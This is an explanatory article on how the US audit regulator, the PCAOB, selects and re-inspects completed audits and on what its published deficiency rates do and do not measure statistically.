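# How the US audit regulator re-inspects completed audits, and what its deficiency rates measure

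## Financial audits and the regulator that inspects them

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the US body that registers, inspects and disciplines the accounting firms that audit public companies. Congress created it in 2002 after a series of accounting frauds that auditors had failed to stop. Each year its staff select several hundred completed audits, review parts of each, and publish the number in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Clients and investors can almost never see these failures themselves, so the inspections are a rare measure of how often skilled professional work falls short unnoticed.

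### What an auditor signs

A public company's managers prepare its financial statements and are responsible for them. The company hires an outside accounting firm, which examines the statements and is responsible for its own opinion on them. The PCAOB calls the company the issuer and one audit of one issuer for one year an engagement. Its *AS 1000* (2024), the standard on an auditor's general responsibilities, requires the auditor to do enough work to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it is big or important enough to matter to an investor. An auditor who obtains this assurance issues an unqualified opinion, usually called a clean opinion, that the statements as a whole present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under the applicable accounting rules.

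An auditor may issue a clean opinion only after following PCAOB standards and obtaining "sufficient appropriate" evidence for the conclusion. The PCAOB's evidence standard, *AS 1105*, defines sufficiency as the quantity of evidence and appropriateness as its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. Riskier accounts require more evidence, but a greater quantity does not make up for poor quality. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the engagement. An opinion can therefore be correct even if the auditor did not meet the requirements for issuing it.

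Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance, short of certainty. What remains is audit risk, the chance of a clean opinion on statements that contain a material misstatement. Auditors usually think of it as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error or fraud occurs, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it. The standards require audit risk to be "low" but don't set a number. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) gives 5% as the common rule of thumb.

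In many audits, the auditor also gives a second opinion, on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), which means the company's own checks on its accounts, such as approvals, reconciliations and limits on who can alter a record. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), the auditor gives an opinion on whether those checks were effective on a particular date, and a single material weakness makes them ineffective. A material weakness is a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that the checks will fail to prevent or catch a material misstatement. It can exist even when the company's published figures are right. Auditors do the two jobs together, as an "integrated" audit. Of the 64 Deloitte audits covered in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), 57 were integrated.

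### Why the buyer cannot judge the work

Doxey and colleagues use a thought experiment to present the typical argument against judging audits by their outcomes alone. Auditor A does almost no work and issues a standard clean report. Auditor B complies with every standard, audits thoroughly, and issues the same report. Material misstatements are fairly rare in public companies' accounts, so A's opinion will probably be accurate. Judged only by outcomes, A did as well as B and was more efficient.

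A client can learn little about its auditor's quality from experience. Suppose 4 companies in 100 give their auditor accounts that contain a material misstatement. An auditor who checks nothing will sign 4 wrong opinions in 100, and one who catches three quarters of the misstatements will sign 1. The other 96 companies get the same correct report from either auditor. Since a company buys one audit a year, it could employ the careless auditor for decades without seeing a reason to complain. Even if that auditor misses a misstatement, the client finds out only if someone later discovers it.

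Economists call this kind of service a credence good, one whose quality the buyer cannot assess even after using it. Defond and Zhang (2025), in *Audit failures*, argue that this worsens a conflict of interest. Auditors are supposed to serve the public, but the management they monitor hires and fires them, and may want a less searching audit than shareholders would. Outsiders could push back if they could see the quality of an audit, but they mostly can't unless there is a financial collapse.

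Audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditor, see more than investors do because they meet the audit partner and can ask questions. Doxey and colleagues asked 17 committee members to make 12 choices each between two hypothetical audit teams. The accuracy of a team's past opinions explained more of the choices than any other feature, but its lead over the quality of the team's communication was not statistically significant. Partner experience, regulatory record and quality controls counted for less. Of the two leading features, a committee can directly observe only communication. In separate interviews, 19 of 20 committee members said that audit quality in the market is strong. They may well be right, but they would have the same impression of a careless firm that issued clean opinions and was courteous in meetings.

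The same paper offers a serious reply: nobody can calculate the risk of a missed misstatement for a single audit, but one can estimate it for the whole market by counting how many companies later have to correct materially wrong accounts. Those counts have been low since 2007, and Doxey and colleagues conclude that audits are in better shape than regulators suggest. They see the worry about auditor A as a worry about accuracy, since A would certainly have missed a misstatement had there been one. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, whose position they quote, holds that a regulator should ask whether the auditor did the work needed to be able to detect a misstatement. The market-wide count leaves out every error that never surfaces, and a client can't use it to learn whether it has hired A or B, because telling them apart requires inspecting the audit files.

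### When firms reviewed each other

For most of the twentieth century, nobody outside the auditing profession routinely checked its work. In Senate hearings of 1933 and 1934 on whether to make audits compulsory, Senator Alben Barkley asked the profession's representative, Colonel Arthur Carter, who audited the auditors. Carter replied, "Our conscience." Charles Niemeier, then a PCAOB board member, retold the exchange in *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a speech that gives his personal view of the history. Congress accepted the profession's offer to do the audits, and the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, let the profession set the auditing standards too.

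Scandals in the 1970s strained that arrangement. The Penn Central railroad went bankrupt, and neither its accounts nor its auditor's reports had shown how bad its finances were. Many companies also turned out to be paying secret bribes abroad. With Congress considering legislation, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own association, offered an alternative called peer review, in which accounting firms would periodically examine one another. A part-time Public Oversight Board would supervise the scheme. The SEC's chief accountant, John Burton, thought people would see peer review as "mutual back scratching".

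*The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) gives the fullest account of peer review and the best test of whether it worked. A firm with SEC-registered clients was reviewed every three years. The reviewers interviewed staff, read a sample of work papers (the auditor's record of procedures, evidence and conclusions), and then issued one public opinion on the whole firm's quality control. The firm could choose to be reviewed by another firm or by a team from the AICPA or an association of accounting firms. In Hilary and Lennox's sample of 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003, 914 were done by another firm. The AICPA forbade two firms from reviewing each other, and the sample contained no such pairs.

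Clients seem to have learned something new from the reviews, although critics doubted that reviewers wanted to find problems, or that they could if a firm hid bad work behind tidy paperwork and well-rehearsed staff. Hilary and Lennox reasoned that clients would ignore the opinions if they were worthless. But in the year after a review, firms with clean opinions gained a net 3.5% in clients, firms with lesser weaknesses lost 0.3%, and the 41 firms with the two worst grades lost 6.8%. Client numbers had shown no such pattern in the year before. The changes were related to weaknesses that clients could not have seen for themselves, but not to those they could have seen. Firms with worse reviews were also more likely to have had clients in trouble with the SEC over misleading accounts. Lennox and Pittman (2010) show that the PCAOB later used the reports to target weaker firms in its first inspections.

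So peer review was informative, at least about the firms in the sample, which were mostly very small. The median firm had 25 staff and one SEC client, and three quarters of the firms had no net change in clients. But reviewers gave more favorable opinions to firms they did not compete with, and a firm could choose its reviewer.

Peer review had a much worse record with the major firms. In 25 years, it never produced an adverse or qualified report on one of them, according to Niemeier's speech for the PCAOB. Reviewers too readily believed that each problem they found was isolated. Arthur Andersen audited both Enron, an energy trader that collapsed in late 2001 after admitting to years of misstated accounts, and WorldCom, a telecoms company that disclosed in 2002 that it had booked billions of dollars of running costs as investments. Andersen received a clean peer review even after Enron had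 revealed its errors.

After watching the system for 25 years, the Public Oversight Board advised Congress to replace it with an independent body. It warned against giving practising auditors even a minority of the seats, because the public members would struggle to dominate a mixed board. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously in 2002.

### What the 2002 Act requires

A firm must now register with the PCAOB before it can audit a public company, and the PCAOB can bar it from doing so. The PCAOB also took over the power to write auditing standards from the profession, though slowly in practice. It adopted the AICPA's existing standards on an interim basis in 2003, and AS 1000 replaces the group of those standards that covered basic principles, according to an SEC notice in the Federal Register (2024).

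Section 104 of the Act, which is now the U.S. Code's *15 USC 7214*, sets out the inspections. Subsection (d) gives the PCAOB three duties each time it inspects a firm:

1. to inspect and review selected engagements, done at various offices and by various people, with the PCAOB making the selection;
2. to evaluate whether the firm's quality control system is sufficient, and how the firm documents and communicates it;
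3. to carry out whatever other testing of the firm's audit, supervisory and quality control procedures is necessary or appropriate.

The first duty is the biggest departure from peer review, which had treated individual audits mainly as evidence about the firm's system. It also covers engagements that are the subject of a lawsuit, which the AICPA had barred its reviewers from examining. How much weight the first duty should have relative to the second is still debated. In *Looking to the Future*, a May 2026 speech, PCAOB board member George Botic argued against any hasty shift from checking audits towards checking systems. Four of the board's five members were new that year.

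The regulator inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 issuers, and at least every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. The firms inspected yearly include the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit about 80% of listed US market value. Together with BDO and Grant Thornton, they make up the six US "global network firms", a group often shown separately in the statistics. The less frequently inspected group includes firms with only a handful of public clients, and many of its members are outside the United States.

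The SEC oversees the PCAOB. It appoints the board and approves its budget and rules, including its auditing standards. Under section 104, the SEC also receives the inspection reports, can request a special inspection, and hears complaints from firms that dispute a final report. The inspected firm sees a draft first, and its reply becomes part of the report. The public version leaves out criticisms of quality control if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

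In 2025 the PCAOB inspected more than 200 firms, 70 of them outside the US, including firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Its inspectors reviewed parts of more than 880 engagements, over 200 of them at the foreign firms, according to the PCAOB's *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, another speech by Botic. That averages about four engagements per firm, but the number varied widely, with 64 at Deloitte alone. A separate programme inspects the auditors of brokers and dealers. It covered 61 firms and 103 audits in 2025, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026), and its results are not included in the deficiency rates for public companies.

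### Reviewing the record and redoing the work

An inspection covers only some areas of a selected audit, and the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* warns that inspections are not meant to find every deficiency. Within the areas they choose, inspectors read the work papers and interview the people who did the work.

This is different from re-performance, which means doing the original work again from its sources. To re-perform the audit of a warehouse's stock, someone would have to count the stock. An inspector reads the auditor's record of the count and asks whether the sample was large enough, whether the auditor tested the list the sample came from, and whether the result supports the conclusion. Inspectors could not re-perform most audits because, as the PCAOB explains in its Deloitte report, they have only what the auditor kept and what the company has published, and no direct access to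 the company's managers or books.

The method therefore relies heavily on the audit file. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* (2004) requires auditors to document their work so that an experienced auditor unconnected to the engagement could understand what they did, what they found and who did it. An outside inspection would hardly be possible without that rule, but the old complaint about peer review still partly applies. Hilary and Lennox point out that PCAOB inspectors also rely on interviews and documents, and that firms know in advance that they are coming, so a firm may still be able to hide some of its deficiencies.

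The most serious findings about individual audits appear in Part I.A of a firm's inspection report. A Part I.A deficiency is a published finding that the firm signed its opinion without having obtained sufficient appropriate evidence to support it. In most cases the inspectors cannot say whether the company's accounts were wrong.

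## How audits are selected, and what the sample can show

A firm's deficiency rate is the share of its inspected audits with at least one Part I.A deficiency. Deloitte's rate for 2025 was 3 audits in 64, or about 5%. Inspectors look for difficult audits, which tends to raise the rate, and review only parts of each one, which lowers it. The rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all Deloitte's audits that lack enough evidence.

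### Three ways of picking an audit

Inspectors choose which audits to review and which parts of them to examine. The firm "has no opportunity to limit or influence" those choices, according to the PCAOB's description of its 2026 procedures. Inspectors generally take the firm's most recently completed audits, and go back to earlier years if there are no recent ones. They review about 2% of all audits by the US firms that the PCAOB inspects annually, according to *Understanding the PCAOB's Latest Inspection Results* (2024) by the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body affiliated with the AICPA.

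Inspectors choose most audits based on risk, looking for those where they think a material misstatement is more likely or the auditing is harder. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Offers Insights from Conversations with Audit Committee Chairs* (2019), a law firm's summary, lists the factors that the PCAOB thinks raise an audit's risk: economic trends, developments at the company or in its industry, the company's market value and changes in it, the audit firm and partner, and inspection history. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) adds large operations in emerging markets, the accounting issues the auditor is likely to meet, and problems found in the audit firm's internal inspections. Neither list gives weights, so an outsider can't work out a particular audit's score.

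Some of these factors concern the client and others concern the auditor. A company that has just bought a competitor is hard to audit, even for a good auditor, because someone must value everything it acquired. A partner with a poor inspection record might do weak work even on an easy client. A risk-based sample therefore contains a larger share of hard audits than the firm's work as a whole and, if the inspectors choose well, a larger share of weak auditors too.

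Inspectors also pick some audits at random. Since 2019, a separate target team has picked a few more to study one topic across several firms. Its first topics were multi-location audits and the new requirement for auditors to describe "critical audit matters", the most challenging parts of an audit, in their public reports. In 2020 it turned to the pandemic. In 2025 its main topics included audit work that firms had sent to offshore service centres and the testing of cash flow statements.

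In 2025, the regulator selected 48 audits based on risk and 12 at random at each Big Four firm, and its target team selected another 4. The corresponding numbers were 22, 6 and 1 for BDO, and 20, 5 and 2 for Grant Thornton. Of the 312 audits across the six firms, 234 (75%) were risk-based selections, 59 (19%) were random and 19 (6%) were chosen by the target team.

### Picking the parts to review

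Inspectors choose which areas of a selected audit to review. They favour areas that are complex, that matter most to the company's accounts, or in which they keep finding deficiencies, and they may add an area to be unpredictable. They choose revenue most often. At the Big Four in 2025, inspectors reviewed revenue in 185 of 256 audits and inventory in 74, so they skipped even revenue in more than a quarter of the audits. The target team's reviews are narrower still because they concentrate on the firm's procedures for the chosen topic.

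Even when inspectors select an audit at random, they mostly review the parts where they expect problems, so those parts are not a random sample of the audit.

### The randomisation project

For its first decade or so, the PCAOB had little need for a representative sample. In a 2017 speech, *Innovative & Robust Audit Profession to Serve Investors and the Public Interest*, then board member Jeanette Franzel described risk-based selection as a remedial tool, meant to make firms fix known weaknesses while keeping the number of inspections manageable. She said it was not designed to give a full picture of a firm, and that the rate of findings among inspected audits "may not provide a reliable estimate of overall audit quality" at that firm.

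In December 2015, Whitehouse (2015) reported in Compliance Week that the PCAOB had opened a project to study its inspection results statistically and to consider selecting some audits for inspection at random. The chairman, James Doty, asked whether some randomisation could "help us make better inferences about how pervasive audit deficiencies may be".

In 2016 Franzel described two opposing guesses about what randomly selected inspections would find, according to *PCAOB contemplates more random inspections* from the Maryland accountants' association (MACPA). Low-risk audits might have fewer deficiencies because they are simpler, or more because firms give them less attention.

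The regulator already had some evidence, because inspectors had for several years been picking a few audits without using the risk criteria. In a late 2016 speech, the PCAOB's *Guided by a Mission*, the head of inspections said the results varied by firm and by year. The deficiencies sometimes resembled those in the risk-based picks and sometimes "differed in a meaningful way". At that time inspectors reviewed about 50 audits a year at each of the largest firms, and they planned to draw part of the 2017 selection at random, using a method that the PCAOB's economists were helping to design.

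Franzel said in a 2017 speech that the project was meant to estimate an overall deficiency rate for each large firm, so that the PCAOB could follow a firm's compliance over time. Statisticians were helping the staff make the estimates, and the Board had seen some preliminary results. The estimates would also test the risk scoring. If audits picked at random were deficient as often as audits picked for risk, the scoring would not be finding weak work. Franzel added that firms would find it harder to guess which audits inspectors would choose and to prepare for those inspections.

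That last point was topical because news had broken a month earlier that a PCAOB employee had improperly given six KPMG auditors advance information about upcoming inspections, as CFO magazine noted in its report on the speech. Such a leak weakens the discipline inspections impose on firms, and it also distorts the deficiency rate. If a firm can tidy the files it knows inspectors will open, those files no longer resemble the rest, and even a random sample would give a rate that is too low.

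At the annually inspected firms, the share of inspected audits that were chosen at random rose from 15% of 337 in 2018 to 22% of 366 in 2019, according to the Center for Audit Quality's guide. The guide also reported that the PCAOB intended to increase the number further. The share in 2025 was no higher, at 19%, though that figure covers only the six largest firms, a somewhat smaller group than in 2019. The PCAOB's stated purpose for random selection has also become more modest. In its 2025 inspection reports, the PCAOB says it selects some audits at random "to provide an element of unpredictability", and it repeats that the selection is not a representative sample of the firm's audits.

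### Does picking hard audits inflate the rate?

The firms argue that the selection method skews the deficiency rate, and that nobody should apply the rate to their work in general. The Center for Audit Quality argues that inspectors choose the most complex audits and the areas that need the most judgment, so the findings do not grade a firm's overall work. The PCAOB agrees with much of this. It also warns that results are "not necessarily comparable over time or among firms", because inspectors look at a different mix of audits and areas each time.

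The warning has a practical basis, because the mix of inspected audits varies by firm and year. An integrated audit can fall short on either of its two opinions. Integrated audits made up 79% of those inspected at Deloitte in 2024 and 89% in 2025, but 62% at BDO in 2025. Each of the Big Four also has 48 risk-based picks, regardless of how many troubled clients it has, so a firm with many will have a harder set than a firm with few.

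Critics find the numbers too valuable to give up. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calls the inspection reports an "irreplaceable measuring stick" for single firms and for the whole industry. The Center for Audit Quality, the firms' own association, also uses them this way. In August 2026 its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) took the latest fall in deficiency rates as a sign that firms were making "meaningful progress", but cautioned that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Both views can be held only if the bias in the rates stays about the same from year to year, because a biased measure can then still show change.

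The mix of selection methods and the attention to the main audit areas changed little between 2024 and 2025. In both years, inspectors selected 48 audits based on risk and 12 at random at each Big Four firm. Across the four firms, reviews of each firm's five most frequently inspected areas totaled 385 in 2024 and 393 in 2025. The published counts don't show whether inspectors changed their idea of a risky audit, or chose easier audits while still labeling them risk-based.

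Each report gives the number of deficient audits that inspectors had picked for risk, so the counts allow a direct test of whether risk-based picks do worse. For Deloitte, the result depends on the year. In 2023, 9 of its 42 risk-based picks were deficient, as were 3 of the 14 others. Both shares are 21%, which seems to answer the firms, since the hard audits did no worse than the rest. In 2025, however, all three deficient audits were among the 48 risk-based picks, and none were among the 16 others.

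With 3 deficient audits in 14, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 5% to 51%. The sample is therefore too small to show whether Deloitte's other audits in 2023 were far better than the risk-based picks or far worse.

The PCAOB gives the same breakdown in its 2026 reports on the other five large firms (*2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP*, *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP*, *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP*, *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C.* and *2025 Inspection Grant Thornton LLP*). The table groups random and target-team picks as "other" because the reports do not separate the deficient audits in those two groups. Deloitte's 2024 figure is a range inferred from the Big Four's overall rate that year, which CLS Blue Sky Blog reports as 20%.

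| Deficient audits | 2023 risk-based | 2023 other | 2024 risk-based | 2024 other | 2025 risk-based | 2025 other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 9 of 42 | 3 of 14 | 9–11 of 48 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 48 | 0 of 16 |
| EY | 19 of 43 | 3 of 16 | 17 of 48 | 1 of 16 | 3 of 48 | 0 of 16 |
| KPMG | 11 of 43 | 4 of 15 | 12 of 48 | 1 of 16 | 8 of 48 | 0 of 16 |
| PwC | 8 of 43 | 2 of 14 | 7 of 48 | 3 of 16 | 5 of 48 | 1 of 16 |
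| BDO | 19 of 22 | 6 of 7 | 17 of 22 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 22 | 2 of 7 |
| Grant Thornton | 13 of 20 | 2 of 8 | 10 of 20 | 3 of 7 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 7 |
| All six | 79 of 213 (37%) | 20 of 74 (27%) | 72–74 of 234 (about 31%) | 9 of 78 (12%) | 36 of 234 (15%) | 3 of 78 (4%) |

Over the three years combined, between 27% and 28% of the audits picked for risk were deficient, against 14% of the others. The firms are therefore right about the direction, and the PCAOB's risk scoring does find weaker audits. The 2023 gap is small enough to be chance, but the 2024 and 2025 gaps are not. If the two groups had the same underlying rate, a gap as large as either would occur less than 1% of the time.

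The pattern is still inconsistent at individual firms, much as the head of inspections described it in 2016. In 2023 the risk-based and other picks did about equally badly at KPMG, BDO and Deloitte. At PwC in 2024 the other picks did slightly worse. The pooled figures fit the guess that simple audits have fewer deficiencies better than the guess that neglect makes them worse, but they aren't conclusive. About a quarter of the "other" audits in 2025 were target-team picks, and inspectors who concentrate on one topic are less likely to find other problems. Simple audits also contain fewer of the complex areas that inspectors prefer to examine.

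The headline deficiency rate is too high to show how a firm performs on its typical client. But an investor in a large company that has just made three acquisitions might reasonably care more about the rate among hard audits, and the risk-based picks are closer to the right sample for that purpose.

### What twelve random audits can show

If the PCAOB published the results of its random picks separately, they would give an unbiased estimate for the firm, meaning one that is right on average over many draws. Its practice of picking hard audits for other inspections would not affect that estimate. This was more or less the aim of the randomisation project, but 12 audits is a very small sample.

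None of Deloitte's 12 random picks in 2025 was deficient. Suppose that a share *p* of all the firm's audits would fail an inspection. The chance that 12 random picks all pass is then

(1 − *p*)¹²

If *p* is 10%, this comes to 28%. A firm with a deficiency in every tenth audit would still get a perfect score from its random picks in more than one year in four. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set the expression equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

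*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

None of the 12 audits picked at random in 2025 was deficient, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the firm's true deficiency rate is 22%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of finding no deficiencies in 12 audits would be less than 5%. The 2025 random picks alone are therefore compatible with a firm in which no audit is deficient and with one in which a fifth of them are.

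None of Deloitte's randomly selected audits was deficient in 2024 either, since all of that year's deficient audits were risk-based selections. The two years together give zero deficient audits in 24, which lowers the upper bound to about 12% if the underlying rate was the same in both years. When there are no failures in *n* trials, the rule of three approximates the upper bound as 3 divided by *n*.

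Pooling firms lowers the upper bound more than pooling two years does. In 2025 Deloitte, EY and KPMG had no deficient audits outside their risk-based picks, so all 36 of their random picks were clean. That gives an upper bound of 8% for the three firms' average deficiency rate. PwC had one deficient audit among the 16 picks that were not risk-based, and the report does not show whether it was one of the 12 random ones. The Big Four therefore had either zero or one deficient audit among 48 random picks. If they had one, the upper bound for their average is between 9% and 10%.

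The same reasoning gives a range for all six firms together. BDO had two deficient audits among six random picks and one target-team pick, so at least one of the deficient audits was a random pick. Between one and three of the 59 random picks in 2025 were therefore deficient, or 2% to 5%. In 2024 the range is one to nine of 59. In 2023 it is five to 20 of 51, which is too wide to be useful. The PCAOB knows the exact numbers and could publish them by adding one column to a table it already prints.

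Even with separate figures, a single firm's rate would be very uncertain. Estimating a rate near 10% to within five percentage points either way takes about 140 random audits. That is more than twice the number that inspectors review in a year at any Big Four firm by all three selection methods combined, and at 12 random audits a year, collecting them would take more than a decade. The current random selections can describe the largest firms as a group, but there are too few to rank individual firms, such as Deloitte and PwC, against each other.

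### Weighting the groups

Throwing away the risk-based picks is wasteful when they make up three quarters of the sample. Statisticians have a standard way to use all the inspections without letting the hard audits count for too much, the stratified estimator. The regulator sorts all of a firm's audits into groups, for example high-risk and ordinary, and draws a random sample from each. It then weights each group's deficiency rate by the group's share of all the firm's audits, and not by its share of the inspections:

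estimated rate = (N₁/N) × (d₁/n₁) + (N₂/N) × (d₂/n₂)

The firm performed N audits, N₁ in the first group and N₂ in the second. Inspectors reviewed n₁ audits from the first group and found d₁ of them deficient. They reviewed n₂ from the second and found d₂ deficient.

A hypothetical firm has 1,000 audits, of which 200 are high-risk with a true deficiency rate of 15% and 800 are ordinary with a rate of 4%. Its overall rate is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 4%, or 6.2%. If inspectors draw 48 audits from the high-risk group and 12 from the ordinary one, then divide the number of deficient audits by 60, they should expect a rate of about 13%, roughly twice the true rate. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the firm's audits removes this bias.

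It doesn't remove the uncertainty. In this example the standard error of the estimate is 4.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate itself. The ordinary audits account for 95% of the variance, because they are four fifths of the firm's work and only 12 of the 800 are inspected. Inspectors who cared only about measurement would draw about 41 of the 60 inspections from the ordinary group, which would cut the standard error to about 3 points. But they would expect to find only four or five deficient audits, compared with seven or eight under the original split. A regulator with 60 inspections has to choose between measuring more precisely and finding more bad audits, and the PCAOB has mostly chosen to find bad audits.

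The method requires a random draw within each group, or at least one that gives each audit a known chance of selection. The PCAOB's sample does not meet this condition as it stands. Inspectors choose the risk-based audits by judgment, so those audits do not represent the high-risk audits they did not choose.

One way around this is to treat the risk-based picks as a separate group. Inspectors have reviewed every audit in that group, so it requires no inference. The random picks then represent the firm's other audits. Because inspectors select only around 2% of audits, those other audits are nearly all of the firm's work, and the weighted estimate is close to the rate among the random picks. It also hardly matters whether inspectors draw the random picks from all audits or only from those left after the risk-based choices.

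For the six firms in 2025, with the risk-based picks weighted as 2% of all audits, this gives an overall rate between 2% and just over 5%, depending on how many of the three uncertain audits were random. Raising that weight to 5% changes the result by less than half a percentage point. The published rate for the same 312 audits is 12.5%. The share of all audits in which inspectors would have found a deficiency appears to be less than half the published rate.

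The estimate gives BDO and Grant Thornton 11 of the 59 random picks whatever their real share of the six firms' audits. A proper calculation would also weight each firm by that share. Random selection has produced a better estimate for the typical audit here, but the sample is too small to make it precise. If three of the 59 were deficient, the upper bound on the deficiency rate would be about 13%, no lower than the headline rate.

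### What partial review leaves out

This weighting does not affect the other bias, which arises because inspectors review only some areas of each audit. They count an audit as deficient if they find at least one Part I.A deficiency in those areas, so they miss failures elsewhere. Reviewing more areas could increase the number of deficient audits but never reduce it. Leaving aside inspectors' own mistakes, the published rate must therefore be lower than or equal to the share of the same audits that would fail a complete review.

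The size of the shortfall depends on how many areas inspectors open and how well they choose. Suppose an audit has eight significant areas and the auditor did too little work in one. Inspectors who review three areas at random will come across it three times in eight. In general, if *k* of *m* areas are deficient and inspectors review *r* of them at random, the chance that they find at least one deficiency is

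1 − C(*m* − *k*, *r*) / C(*m*, *r*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* things from *a*. With two bad areas in eight, the chance rises to 64%. Partial review is thus fairly good at catching audits that are poor throughout and much worse at catching a single lapse. If every deficient audit had one bad area in eight and inspectors opened three at random, a published rate of 5% would correspond to a true rate of about 13%.

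Inspectors should do better than random selection would, because they choose what to review deliberately. They have good reasons to focus on revenue and inventory, but this leaves some areas almost unexamined, and deficiencies do turn up there. In 2024 inspectors reviewed the auditing of leases in three Deloitte audits and found deficiencies in two. In 2023, according to the PCAOB's figures, they did not review leases in any of the firm's 56 inspected audits, so they would have missed any similar failures. At KPMG in 2025, they reviewed "other assets" in four of 64 audits and found deficiencies in two. These counts don't show that half of all such work is deficient, since inspectors presumably chose those areas because something about them looked difficult.

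The bias also makes deficiency rates harder to compare. If inspectors review four areas per audit at one firm and two at an equally good firm, the first firm will have a higher rate. Likewise, a firm's rate will rise from one year to the next if inspectors review more areas per audit, even if the quality of its audits hasn't changed.

A regulator could estimate the shortfall by reviewing a few randomly chosen audits in full and comparing the deficiencies found with those that inspectors would have found in the areas they usually choose. It would take less work to add one randomly chosen area to each randomly selected audit and report those areas separately. The PCAOB already picks some areas for unpredictability, but its tables don't separate them from the rest. While that remains true, even a very large random sample of audits would measure only how often inspectors find a deficiency in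 the areas they usually review, and the share of audits with a deficiency anywhere is higher by an unknown amount.

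## How a selected audit is re-examined

In 2025 inspectors reviewed Deloitte audits, mostly of accounts for fiscal years ending in 2024. The PCAOB published the results in August 2026, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. Before publication a firm has four chances to dispute a possible deficiency: in conversation with the inspectors, in a written reply to them, in a response to the draft report, and by asking the SEC for a review. Cohn (2026) reported in June, in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, that the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had outlined plans to revamp the inspection programme.

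### Reading the file

The PCAOB tells a firm in advance which audits it will review and which parts of each, according to an earlier edition of the Center for Audit Quality's guide. Auditors must assemble the final file by a fixed deadline after they sign. A firm that learned of its inspections before that deadline could fill gaps in the file without leaving a trace. After the deadline, under AS 1215, auditors can add papers but not remove any, and each addition must carry a date, a name and a reason. The PCAOB recently made the deadline earlier, partly to leave less time for improper changes and partly so that inspections could start sooner, as it explained in a filing with the SEC.

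Inspectors read the work papers to check whether the auditors followed the required procedures and noticed any material departures from the accounting rules. They also look at how the firm handled potential adjustments to the accounts. For example, an auditor who found an error and let the company leave it uncorrected should have recorded why that was acceptable.

Interviewing the audit team can help inspectors understand an ambiguous note or find a workpaper they overlooked. But under AS 1215, a spoken explanation alone is not enough to show that auditors performed a test that is not documented in the file.

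Inspectors talk to only one person at the company, the chair of the audit committee. The PCAOB offers to speak with nearly all the chairs at the US issuers whose audits it inspects, according to its *information for audit committees*, and in 2020 its inspectors spoke to nearly 300 of them. The Center for Audit Quality lists the usual topics, such as how often the auditor and the committee talk, what the committee expects, and what the auditor told it about sensitive estimates. Chairs can tell inspectors whether the auditor kept the committee informed, but they are unlikely to know whether the auditor tested a large enough sample of invoices.

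### The comment form

If inspectors cannot find enough evidence in the file, they first discuss the problem with the firm, which may direct them to other papers. If they still have doubts, they issue a comment form, a written notice describing the possible deficiency and requesting a reply. They typically also discuss the issue with the audit team and the firm's leaders, according to IAS Plus' *Heads Up*, a summary of the PCAOB's guidance for audit committees.

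The firm can send more information with its written reply, or explain why it thinks the work was sufficient. Inspectors then decide whether the reply settles the matter and, if not, whether to include it in the draft report. For Part I.A, they consider whether the firm had enough evidence when it signed the audit report, so a firm cannot remove a deficiency by doing the missing work after receiving a comment form.

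The PCAOB says that a published deficiency does not establish legal liability or decide whether the firm's conduct deserves a sanction. Serious cases can go through a separate enforcement process, in which a hearing officer takes evidence and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. Inspectors can refer cases to the PCAOB's enforcement staff or to the SEC.

### Contesting the draft before the Board

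After an internal review, the PCAOB sends the firm a draft report, and the firm has 30 days to respond. The firm can object to a finding for any reason, such as a factual error or an overly strict reading of a standard, because the Board has full authority to change what its staff wrote. King & Spalding's *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026), a memo from a law firm that represents auditors, advises firms to state their disagreement as early as the comment form, so that the record is consistent.

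Under the US Code's *Inspections of registered public accounting firms* (2019), the Board can revise the draft or have inspectors do more work before it issues a final report. The report becomes final when a majority of the Board approves it.

The law makes the firm's response part of the report, but the firm can ask the PCAOB to keep passages confidential. The PCAOB "routinely grants" such requests for passages about points it dropped or errors it corrected, so the public record may not show a successful objection. Readers of Deloitte's 2025 report, for example, cannot tell how many audits the staff originally proposed to call deficient.

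Deficiency rates count only the findings that remain after these disputes. If firms objected more often, or the Board became more willing to agree with them, the published rate would fall even if the audits were no better.

### Taking a finding to the SEC

Under section 104(h) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a firm that fails to persuade the Board can ask the SEC to review the finding. The SEC's Rule 140 sets out the procedure (Federal Register, 2010). The firm must have objected to the finding in its response to the draft report, unless the finding first appeared in the final report.

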